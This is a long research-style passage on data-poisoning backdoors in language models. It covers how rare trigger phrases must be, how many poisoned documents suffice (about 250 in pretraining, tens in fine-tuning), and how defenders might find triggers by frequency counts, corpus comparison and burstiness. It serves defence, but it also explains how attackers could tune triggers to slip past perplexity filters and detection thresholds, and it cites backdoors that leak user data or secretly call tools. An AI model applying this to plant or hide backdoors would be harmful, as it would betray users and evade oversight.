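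A model can act on inputs that lack its trigger phrase even when that phrase is rare on the web. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) trained a model to contact an outside server when its input contained a certain phrase. All nine phrases they tried were rare in web text and similar sources. With short medical phrases, the model also contacted the server on 28–29% of inputs that lacked the phrase. A model trained to contact the server regardless of the input did so 32% of the time, so the medical phrases hardly made the behavior selective. Phrases that read like exam instructions worked better, and the model contacted the server on only 0–18% of inputs that lacked them.

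Triggers made of several separate words can be more selective. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used triggers of one to five ordinary technical words that could appear anywhere in a query, and report that longer triggers caused fewer false firings. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put two common words in different parts of the prompt. In one of their tests, the attack success rate was 100%, and the backdoor fired on fewer than 2.06% of prompts with an incomplete trigger. Even that rate could expose the backdoor. If 1% of ordinary prompts contained part of the trigger (a hypothetical figure), a 2% rate would mean about 200 accidental firings per million prompts.

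To illustrate how much similarity could shrink the space, assume that each word in a trigger has ten interchangeable versions, including itself. Actual leakage varies from one backdoor to another, and Souly and colleagues' near-trigger accuracy is one way to measure it. Every three-word phrase then belongs to a group of 1,000 that would all activate the same backdoor, and the 125 trillion combinations form 125 billion groups. The attacker has to keep a whole group below the ceiling. Because three trillion is more than the number of groups, the earlier argument no longer guarantees that most three-word triggers are rare enough. It still holds for four-word triggers, which form 6.25 × 10^14 groups, because the ceiling excludes at most 0.5% of them. In this example, the attacker needs about one extra word to make up for leakage.

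### Cleaning and perplexity filters

Text cleaning has almost no effect on the number of usable phrases. Corpus builders strip out markup, drop pages that look like junk and often delete repeated lines. These steps can eliminate strings of odd symbols, but they act on characters, lines and pages, so they don't target unusual combinations of ordinary words within a sentence.

Perplexity filters are a more serious obstacle, because they detect words that don't fit. ONION, one of the defences that Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested, flags any word whose removal makes the rest of the text much more predictable. It works much like the deletion test that Yang and colleagues ran on film reviews. Even common words can stand out in this way. When Huang and colleagues added one common word to the end of short emotional messages, perplexity rose by 572, and when they added two it rose by 1,294. The increases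 for tweets were only 54 and 115.

A word that suits its context can escape such a filter. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this weakness in its own detector, whose score gives little weight to tokens that the context makes predictable. An attacker might therefore prefer a word that is common in the field, but ordinary users in that field would then set off the backdoor more often.

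The ceiling on accidental firing favours surprising phrases, and a perplexity filter penalises them. Whether any phrase can satisfy both depends on its length. A rate of one in three trillion corresponds to about 41.5 bits of surprise in total, because 2^41.5 is about three trillion. The average per word is as follows:

| Words in the phrase | Minimum average surprise per word |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20.7 bits |
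| 3 | 13.8 bits |
| 5 | 8.3 bits |
| 8 | 5.2 bits |

Ordinary prose averages 5.3 bits per word. A three-word phrase rare enough to fall below the ceiling is far more surprising per word than normal text, so a filter could in principle catch it. An eight-word phrase can be equally rare without containing anything odd. The earlier estimate gives about six trillion typical eight-word phrases, and their average rate is already below the ceiling.

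In practice, filters will probably perform worse on short phrases than this calculation suggests. It uses rates across all text, but "tugboat" is much less surprising in an article about harbours. A strict filter would also raise many false alarms, because so many rare words are harmless names.

### Getting the phrase to the model

The trigger also has to reach the deployed model. An attacker with an account can type any phrase, so this requirement rules out none. But if the attacker needs unsuspecting users to type the trigger, it rules out nearly every rare phrase, because people almost never write them. The backdoor in Zhang and Pei's experiments steals personal data from the model's users, and it responds to common words from their field.

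There are less reliable ways around this. Zhang, Guan and colleagues asked innocent questions that led the chatbot to use the trigger word in its answer. This worked in 22% to 65% of attempts, depending on the model and the amount of poisoned data. ONION checks what the user types, so it missed a trigger that only the chatbot had written.

Delivery is thus the tightest constraint on attacks that depend on unsuspecting users. If the attacker can type the trigger, plausibility matters most for phrases of up to about five words, provided someone is running a filter. Rarity alone excludes nearly all single words but only a tiny share of combinations of four or more words.

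### Trying every phrase

A defender can test every word in a model's vocabulary as a possible trigger. Suppose each word needs 20 test prompts and the model can answer 100 prompts a second (both invented figures). Testing 50,000 words would then take less than three hours. The 100,278 tokens of OLMo 2 1B, one of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used, would take about twice as long. *TokenScanner* scans a full vocabulary this way to find triggers in image-model add-ons. It can also find parts of longer triggers, since these parts often work by themselves.

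Testing every possible phrase quickly becomes impossible as phrases get longer. The second column below is based on the same speed, and the third on 10,000 times as much computing power.

| Words in the phrase | 100 prompts a second | 1 million prompts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 1 second |
| 2 | 16 years | 14 hours |
| 3 | 790,000 years | 79 years |
| 4 | 40 billion years | 4 million years |

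If similar phrases all activate the backdoor, the defender needs to test only one from each group. If each position has ten interchangeable words, as assumed earlier, the faster system could test all three-word groups in about a month, but four-word groups would take about 400 years. A well-funded laboratory might therefore find a short trigger if many similar phrases also activate the backdoor. It could not rely on this method, though, because it would not know in advance which phrases belong together or how long the trigger is.

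*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) is more pessimistic and calls a search over the entire vocabulary of many modern language models computationally infeasible. That seems too strong for single tokens, at least when testing each one takes only a few prompts, but it is certainly true of longer phrases. Search algorithms that don't try every candidate have similar trouble. In *Patronus* (2025), the search found single-token triggers more easily than whole-word triggers, and for several models it also returned triggers that nobody had planted.

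The defender must also elicit and recognise the payload. In an example from Khilar, the backdoor makes a model agree with a user's wrong answer to a factual question. A tester who typed the exact trigger but asked for the capital of Peru without suggesting a wrong city would see a normal reply. Each additional kind of payload requires more test prompts, which increases the times in the table accordingly.

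Searching the corpus is more promising than guessing, because a trigger that a model learned from a corpus must occur in it. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built indexes of open corpora that can count a phrase's occurrences in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. Looking up all 125 trillion three-word combinations at that speed would still take about 79,000 years, so it is better to start from the phrases that the corpus contains. The indexes cover five trillion tokens, with at least two quadrillion distinct n-grams of all lengths. That is far too many to test on a model, but most long n-grams occur only once and can be ruled out, because an attacker has to repeat the trigger across many poisoned documents.

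## How many poisoned documents a trigger needs

The more often an attacker has to repeat a trigger, the easier it is for a defender to find by counting. Researchers who studied pretraining used to express the amount of poison as a share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, all containing the same phrase. In more recent experiments, a few hundred documents were enough, which is much easier to overlook.

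### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch to test whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The corpora therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and trained each combination with three random seeds.

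The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger, a rare string. To measure how well the backdoor worked, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest, a more than twentyfold drop in share.

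Anthropic's charts of these runs show the backdoor appearing, as a rise in perplexity, after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models and about 150 to 250 in the smallest. In the smallest model, the run with 250 documents ended with a much smaller increase than in the larger models. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have stopped just short of the threshold.

A second experiment used a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share.

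The attack also needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same batch, the set of training data a model processes before each update to its weights. When batches consisted entirely of poisoned examples, the attack took four batches, or about 4,100 examples, whether they came early, midway or late in training. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. Documents planted on the web would normally end up in different batches, so the experiments with scattered documents are the better guide for a defender.

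### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples for simple behaviours

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to have the German-switching backdoor. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned ones to succeed more than 80% of the time.

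The researchers fitted a formula to these results in which the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Under that formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number by only about five. Many other formulas would fit the same data, as the researchers acknowledge, so this one can't safely be used to predict the number needed for much larger datasets.

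The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, made a bigger difference. When Souly and colleagues raised its multiplier from 1 to 16, the number of examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20.

These backdoors were also fairly precise. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally on 93% of requests with a similar-looking phrase and on all requests with neither phrase. In the Pythia experiments, batches with many poisoned examples made the model more likely to react to similar phrases, but later training on clean text quickly corrected this.

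*The 'Sure' Trap*, by Tan, Huang and Li (2025), found a similar threshold for another behaviour. They taught models to answer "Sure" when a request ended with a trigger word. About 50 poisoned examples were enough for datasets of both 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and for Llama models with both one billion and eight billion parameters. When all the requests in the training data were harmless, the number rose to about 150.

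Backdoors that trigger more complex behaviour can need far more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent, a model that can operate software tools, secretly call a tool. In 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. Here too, the poisoned share of the training data had no consistent effect. But the clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this was a much narrower test than Souly and colleagues ran.

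None of these counts guarantees that a backdoor will last. Further fine-tuning on clean data removed the Llama backdoor almost completely, and 100 examples of correct behaviour cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from pretraining can survive realistic later training, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that such backdoors survived in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or for backdoors that insert faulty code.

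Larger models might even need fewer poisoned documents. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more easily from small amounts of poisoned data.

### When the share of poison matters

For some kinds of poisoning, the percentage of training examples that are poisoned may matter more than their number. In *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a general fondness for a person, country or religion by training them on examples written by a model that already had it, with any mention of the person, country or religion removed. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both mixes were 40% poisoned. They conclude that the percentage matters, but the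 comparison is weak evidence because 2,000 poisoned examples may already have produced the full effect. A better test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and vary the number of clean ones.

A reader's comment on their post offers a plausible reason the two kinds of attack might differ. A general preference has no rare trigger, so every clean example trains the model against it. When the attack uses a rare trigger such as "marmalade tugboat", a clean page about boiling eggs doesn't change how the model responds to that phrase.

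The share also matters for general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting clean text, and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. They did not test backdoors, so their finding doesn't contradict the result of Souly and colleagues.

### Common words need more poison

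If clean text interferes only when it contains the trigger, a common trigger should need more poison than a rare one. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) tested this in *BFClass* on 42,500 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive. They inserted a trigger word at random positions in some reviews and labelled those reviews positive. They then trained BERT, an older language model, to classify the reviews, and looked for the smallest share of poisoned reviews that gave an attack success rate above 90%.

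That share rose almost linearly with the word's document frequency. A line along the lower edge of the measurements gives a rough minimum:

minimum poisoned share (%) = 0.15 + 0.092 × document frequency (%)

Both quantities must be percentages, because the researchers list a minimum of 65 reviews for the rarest words, which is 0.15% of 42,500. If the constants were fractions, the minimum would be more than 6,000. A word that never occurs in the clean data needs about 64 poisoned reviews, plus one more for every 11 clean reviews that contain the word.

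Clean occurrences weaken the link because they train the classifier to ignore the word. "Director", for example, appears in roughly 2,400 of the reviews, and about half of those are presumably negative. If the classifier treated the word as proof of a positive review, it would misclassify about 1,200 clean reviews. Treating an invented word the same way causes no such errors, because every review that contains it is labelled positive.

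But according to the fitted line, "director" needs 282 poisoned reviews, far fewer than 1,200. The classifier probably learns to react to a "director" that doesn't fit its sentence rather than to the word in general. The effect of position supports this. With 0.5% of the reviews poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.56% when "director" always appeared at the same position and 22.85% when its position was random. A common word at an unusual position is effectively a rare feature. It is also easy to find, since counting words by position showed "director" about 20 times as often at that position as at others.

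Rare words were also easier to link to a payload in other experiments, but the size of the advantage varied. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous" at a fixed poisoning rate of 5%, also on IMDb, and found a stronger link for the rarer words. In *BadNL* (2020), success was close to 100% in most settings, so rare words had only a slight advantage. Word frequency probably matters most when there are barely enough poisoned documents for the trigger to work.

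Tan and colleagues found almost no difference between "make", "xylophone" and a rare Chinese character as triggers. They always put the trigger at the end of the request, where "make" seldom occurs naturally, which may be why it worked as well as the others. With fewer than 100 poisoned examples, however, models trained with "make" as the trigger were less consistent when it was absent, and sometimes answered "Sure" anyway.

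Clean occurrences of a trigger may matter less once a model has learned the backdoor. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) fine-tuned a backdoored model on clean text and found that triggers as common as "the" still worked. So a defender can't assume that ordinary use of a trigger word during fine-tuning will erase a backdoor from pretraining.

### Why rare triggers stand out in labelled data

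When the texts have labels, a defender can take all the documents containing a word and calculate what share have the most common label in that group. This share is the word's label purity. If "tugboat" appears in ten reviews and eight are positive, its purity is 80%.

The table applies the fitted line to the 42,500 reviews. It assumes that half of the clean reviews containing the word are positive and that the poisoned reviews didn't contain it before they were poisoned.

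| Clean reviews with the word | Minimum poisoned reviews | Label purity after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 100% |
| 10 | 65 | 93% |
| 100 | 73 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 156 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 984 | 54% |

High purity alone does not prove that a word is a trigger, since a word that occurs only once always has a purity of 100%. But if a neutral word appeared in 64 reviews, those reviews would almost never all have the same label by chance. Li and colleagues therefore plotted purity against document frequency, and the rare triggers stood out. Many text classifiers also replace rare words with a single "unknown" symbol, which removes the trigger.

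Li and colleagues considered words of medium frequency the hardest to defend against, and tested words found in about 5% of the reviews. At that frequency, the clean reviews hide most of the imbalance, and a purity of 55% or 57% is normal for a word that isn't a trigger. A z-score can still detect a small excess because it takes the number of reviews into account. Very common words hide the imbalance only slightly better and need far more poison, which makes it more likely that someone will notice bad labels in a random sample or that the classifier will lose accuracy.

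### Turning the line into a detection threshold

The fitted line gives the minimum number of poisoned reviews that should contain a word if it is a working trigger. Li and colleagues use this minimum to detect triggers. First, ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words, picks the most suspicious word in each review. The method then counts how often ELECTRA picked each word in positive reviews and in negative ones, and keeps the larger count. If that count is above the minimum for the word's frequency, the method flags the word as a trigger.

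ELECTRA picked "director" 393 times, above the word's threshold of 282. It picked "the" 713 times, below the threshold of 3,679, which is higher because the word is so common. It picked "beginnings" four times, below the threshold of 65.

Across three collections of reviews, the method found every trigger with no false alarms. It then removed at least 95% of the poisoned reviews. On IMDb, this cut the attack success rate from 94.9% to 16.2%, about the same as the 17.0% for a classifier trained only on the clean reviews. The method needs both of its parts. Without ELECTRA, only 1.8% of the words it flagged on IMDb were triggers.

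However, the attacks in these tests could have been smaller. Each trigger was in 1% of the reviews, which is 425 on IMDb. If only 282 reviews had been poisoned for "director" and ELECTRA had picked the word at the same rate, the count would have been about 260, and the method would have missed the trigger. The line is below the measured minimums, so many words have some extra margin.

A more serious problem is that the threshold grows with the dataset. In a collection of ten million reviews, 0.15% is 15,000 reviews. If Souly and colleagues are right that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, about 64 might still be enough, and the threshold would be far too high. Li and colleagues fitted the line on a single collection, so their data can't show whether the number needed grows with the dataset. A safer threshold would be a fixed 64 plus 0.092 for each clean document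 that contains the word.

The line also depends on the model. Li and colleagues repeated the measurements with two other classifiers and found that larger networks needed less poisoned data and had a flatter line. A defender would have to refit the line for each new model.

### Length, rarity and leakage

A backdoor with a rare trigger phrase can still activate on inputs that don't contain the phrase. Lai and colleagues compared nine rare phrases and found that this happened far more often with short medical phrases than with ones that read like exam instructions. The exam-style phrases also activated the backdoor on 94–95% of inputs that contained them, and some had fairly common parts. Lai and colleagues therefore think length mattered more than rarity.

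The evidence that length matters is weak. It comes from nine phrases tested on one model, and one of the most precise was a short heading for a list of answers, about as long as the medical phrases that leaked. The precise phrases also had a fixed format and a predictable place in the prompt, which could explain the result equally well. Lai and colleagues leave the cause open. Still, a detector should count long sequences as well as short ones and should not drop a phrase just because its parts are common.

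### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean text without the trigger had little effect in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but it can also make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* using lists of numbers. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists answered Michael in English every time. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

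They found the same effect in other settings:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With contrasting clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading a handwritten digit as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Every training set in the third row's experiment had 970 examples. The model gave more bad answers when 194 examples were poisoned and 776 were clean than when all 970 were poisoned.

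Clarke and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous training data. If every training example is a number list for Michael, the German habit could belong with either Michael or number lists. The model tends to link it to the lists, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Including clean lists for other users rules out the lists as the cue and leaves the name as the trigger.

They express this in a simple regression model:

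L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is how much of the behaviour appears with the trigger, from 0 to 1. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q, also from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

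With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. But with only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed 0.06, no matter how much clean data there is. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B also needed a minimum of about 500 poisoned lists to learn the German backdoor.

The clean data has to resemble the poison for the effect to appear. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the model stopped answering in German. The effect also disappeared when they removed the names. Clean data that contains the trigger weakens the trigger's link to the behavior, while clean examples of the same kind of task without the trigger can strengthen that link or make it more specific. Unrelated text may do little.

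The regression model doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues also didn't test pretraining, where there is always plenty of ordinary text for contrast. Defenders who test suspicious documents by training a model on them should include similar clean documents, because training on the suspicious ones alone can make them look harmless.

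### How much repetition a detector may assume

The minimum depends on the behaviour and the stage of training:

| Behaviour | Stage | Poisoned examples needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Pretraining | 250 worked, 100 did not | Souly and colleagues |
| Switching to German | Fine-tuning | 50–90, or 20 at a high learning rate | Souly and colleagues |
| Answering "Sure" | Fine-tuning | About 50, or 150 with harmless requests only | Tan and colleagues |
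| Labelling a review positive | Fine-tuning | About 64 for a very rare word | Li and colleagues |
| Answering in German after training on number lists | Fine-tuning | About 500 | Clarke and colleagues |
| Calling a tool in secret | Fine-tuning | About 1,000, none below 750 | *SilentCall* |

These numbers are not fully comparable. Clarke and colleagues trained on their data ten times, so 500 poisoned lists amounted to 5,000 exposures, while Souly and colleagues used each fine-tuning example once. The studies also define success differently.

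A detector searching pretraining data for gibberish backdoors with rare, fixed trigger phrases could reasonably ignore phrases found in fewer than 100 documents. A cutoff of 50 would be safer, because nobody has tested the largest models, which may learn from fewer examples. But halving the cutoff would give the detector about 2.8 times as many sequences to examine, assuming the exponent of 0.68 that fitted the web counts of five-word sequences.

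In fine-tuning data, the cutoff should be about 20, or lower if the learning rate is unusually high. Complex behaviours seem to need more repetition, but a defender doesn't know the payload in advance, so they can't raise the cutoff on that basis.

The detector should count occurrences as well as documents. Anthropic points out that an attacker with only one page in the corpus could make that page longer. It is unclear how well a longer page would replace separate documents, particularly if the number of training updates matters.

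A common trigger's total count is weak evidence of poisoning, because most occurrences are harmless. The BERT results suggest that at least 8% of the documents containing the trigger would be poisoned, but this figure comes from one classifier and one set of film reviews. Applying it to a large language model would be risky, especially when the trigger always appears in an unusual position.

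## What a planted phrase looks like in frequency counts

The simplest detector counts the phrases in a corpus and flags the unusual ones. Attackers favour phrases that are rare in natural text, but planting a trigger in 250 documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, makes it one of the most common phrases of its length. A defender who searches only the rarest phrases would therefore miss it.

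### How many innocent phrases are as common

Google's Web 1T counts give a rough idea of the competition. In about a trillion words of web text, 1.18 billion five-word sequences occur at least 40 times. By the Zipf formula given earlier, with exponent a, the number that occur at least 250 times is

1.18 billion × (40/250)^(1/a)

An exponent of 1 gives about 190 million sequences. An exponent of 0.7, which is close to the value that fitted five-word sequences from the web, gives about 90 million. The same formula works for other cutoffs:

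| Occurrences | Five-word sequences, exponent 1 | Five-word sequences, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 940 million | 860 million |
| At least 100 | 470 million | 320 million |
| At least 250 | 190 million | 86 million |
| At least 1,000 | 47 million | 12 million |

Buck and colleagues found 264 billion distinct five-word sequences in a web corpus of similar size. Very roughly, a five-word trigger planted 250 times would be more common than 99.9% of them. A defender who knew the count was exactly 250 would still find at least half a million ordinary sequences with the same count.

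Most of these sequences are ordinary. In the samples that Franz and Brants published, "serve as the individual" occurs 234 times and "serve as the institution" 279 times. But "ceramics company" is followed by an exclamation mark 4,432 times and by a full stop only 92 times, presumably because many pages carried the same advertisement.

The estimate assumes that one exponent holds between 40 and 250 occurrences, which is a fairly short stretch of the curve. It also assumes that the defender's corpus resembles Google's in size and content. Google left duplicates in, so a deduplicated corpus would have fewer sequences above the cutoff. A larger corpus would have more, with about two billion five-word sequences reaching 250 occurrences in ten trillion words of similar text, under either exponent. The estimate counts occurrences rather than documents, so it includes a sequence that one document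 repeats 250 times.

A model could work through a list of 90 million phrases, which is too long for anyone to read. At the invented speed used earlier, testing the list would take between six and 15 months, depending on the exponent. With 10,000 times as much computing power, it would take about an hour at most. Counting is still very useful for narrowing the search, because testing every five-word combination is not feasible. Also testing sequences of two to four words would roughly triple the work, and the defender would still need prompts that bring out the payload.

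### Comparing the corpus with an older one

Even if a planted phrase's count is unremarkable on its own, it is high compared with the phrase's past frequency. A defender can look for this by comparing the new corpus with a reference corpus, such as a trusted collection or an earlier web crawl. The phrase's expected count is its count in the reference corpus, scaled for the difference in size. If "marmalade tugboat" occurred 20 times in a reference corpus of one trillion words, it should occur about 40 times in a new corpus of two trillion.

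The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when occurrences are independent and have a fixed average rate. For a phrase absent from a trillion-word reference, the highest plausible average in another trillion words is about three (the 95% limit discussed earlier). At that average, the probability of 250 or more occurrences is less than one in 10^374, so chance cannot explain such a jump.

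The same 250 occurrences are much harder to spot in a common phrase. If the expected count is 10,000, the Poisson distribution has a standard deviation of 100, so an excess of 250 is 2.5 standard deviations. Chance alone produces an excess that large about 0.6% of the time. A test that flagged every such excess would raise more than a million false alarms across 190 million phrases.

The test looks for phrases that are both new and frequent. Newness alone is not suspicious, because most long phrases in any new text have not appeared before. The test works only if the reference corpus does not contain the poisoned documents. If the reference is an earlier crawl that already includes them, the expected count is also about 250, and the planted phrase does not stand out.

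### What else jumps from zero to hundreds

Ruling out chance does not show that someone planted the phrase, because new topics also make phrases more common. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) compared biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 2024, and "omicron" and "metaverse" were among the words with the largest percentage increases. Both would look like triggers when measured against a reference corpus from 2020.

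News events have the same effect over a few days. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, by Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues, examines a San Francisco newspaper from the 1900s. A great fire struck Jacksonville, Florida, on 3 May 1901, and all of the study's statistical tests flagged "Jacksonville" as unusually frequent on 5 May. The tests were right that the newspaper was using the word more than usual, so a better statistical model would not remove this kind of false alarm in a search for planted phrases.

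Some innocent phrases resemble a planted trigger even more closely. In 2004, website owners competed to reach the top of Google's results for the meaningless phrase "nigritude ultramarine". Sharoff, in *Know thy corpus!*, found traces of the contest in ukWaC, a collection of British web pages from 2005. The contestants had no language model in mind, but they deliberately put a rare phrase on many web pages, and a defender could hardly tell this from an attack by frequency alone.

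Everyday vocabulary changes too, and recently it has changed quickly. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) compared each word's actual 2024 frequency with a projection from its 2021 and 2022 frequencies. During the pandemic, the words used more than expected were almost all related to content, such as the drug name "remdesivir". In 2024 they were almost all related to style, which suggests chatbot use. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 such style words and found that their share of the text in abstracts rose from 0.240% in 2015 to 0.548% in 2025. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), the share of full-text papers that use "underscore" six or more times rose from 0.013% to 1.37% in three years. Expected counts from a pre-2023 reference corpus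 are therefore badly out of date for some common words, and probably for the phrases that contain them.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing* measures excess frequency as a gap (observed minus expected) and as a ratio (observed divided by expected). It counts a gap as large if it exceeds one abstract in a hundred. In Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, 250 documents containing a planted phrase would be fewer than two in a million, so the gap would be too small to notice. Only the ratio would be useful, because it would be enormous, but it would also be enormous for every new drug, product and slogan.

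A reference corpus with a different mix of sources causes further false alarms. In Sharoff's figures, "anxiously" is six times as frequent in the British National Corpus as in ukWaC, because ukWaC contains much less fiction. None of these studies counts how many phrases go from zero to hundreds between two crawls, so the number of false alarms on a real training corpus is unknown, though probably large given how many new names and products appear every year.

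### Burstiness

The Poisson calculation also goes wrong because it treats each occurrence of a word as independent. A document that mentions a boycott once is likely to mention it again. Linguists call words that cluster this way bursty.

*Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)* (Church and Gale, 1995) compares words with nearly equal counts in 85,432 news stories. If f occurrences fall at random among D documents, the expected number of documents containing the word is D × (1 − e^(−f/D)). "Somewhat" occurred 1,013 times and appeared in 979 stories, compared with about 1,007 expected. "Boycott" occurred 1,009 times but appeared in only 676 stories, compared with about 1,003 expected.

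Church and Gale describe a better model, proposed by Slava Katz. It assumes that most documents have no chance of containing the word because they are about something else, and that the word's rate varies among the rest. For "boycott", the Poisson distribution predicts that about six stories will contain the word twice or more. Katz's model, fitted to the word's two counts, predicts about 220.

Tests that ignore burstiness overstate how surprising a count is. Lijffijt and colleagues compared each of three two-year periods of the newspaper with the other two. At a significance level of 0.1%, a test that assumes independent occurrences flagged 141, 113 and 119 words as unusually frequent. They then drew random sets of whole articles from the comparison periods, keeping each article's repetitions together, and checked how often each word was at least as frequent in those sets. This method flagged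 only 73, 46 and 66 words, so about half of the original alarms were false.

Counting documents instead of occurrences removes much of the problem. Sharoff uses a more refined method, which calculates the typical value and spread of each word's frequency across the texts that contain it, using statistics that extreme texts barely affect. It then caps any frequency more than 2.24 spreads above the typical value. The figures below show the effect on four words from the British National Corpus, along with two measures of burstiness that Katz proposed.

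| Word | Occurrences | Texts containing it | Share of those that repeat it | Average uses when repeated | Frequency rank before and after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gastric | 2,057 | 65 | 37% | 84.0 | 3,763 → 16,727 |
| moon (noun) | 2,065 | 701 | 49% | 5.0 | 3,746 → 3,275 |
| thoroughly | 2,042 | 1,100 | 41% | 3.1 | 3,783 → 2,647 |
| toothbrush | 183 | 123 | 28% | 2.7 | 19,676 → 12,017 |

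"Gastric" ranks high because of a medical journal that makes up less than 1% of the corpus. Capping also lowered the count of "nigritude", which contest pages repeated many times.

A detector that used capped or document-level counts would drop many bursty names and technical terms from its list. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, each poisoned document contained the trigger once, so 250 occurrences were spread across 250 documents and capping would barely change the count. The trigger would be spread as evenly as the word "somewhat", which is odd for a phrase with such specific words. Still, an even spread is only weak evidence of poisoning. Church and Gale found that their rarest words departed less from chance than words of middling frequency did, and Sharoff tested single words, leaving longer sequences for later work. Many innocent phrases also occur exactly once per page.

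### Licences, templates and deduplication

Software licences are the clearest case. Merrill and colleagues found a 64-token passage from the Apache licence about 45,000 times in the Pile, and a block of code that loads Linux sound libraries 213,000 times. Programmers paste such text at the top of a file, so it tends to appear once in each of many unrelated documents. Web pages also contain repeated text, such as cookie notices and shop footers.

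Corpus builders remove some of this by deduplication. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) developed two methods in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. The first deletes the extra copies of any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document. It sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other, so they can be found in one pass through the sorted list.

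The second method removes whole documents that are nearly the same. It compares their sets of five-token sequences and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either. If this similarity is s, the probability that the method picks out the pair for a closer check is

1 − (1 − s^20)^450

This is 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8 but 0.04% for 0.5. The method then removes a document if changing less than a fifth of its text would turn it into the other document.

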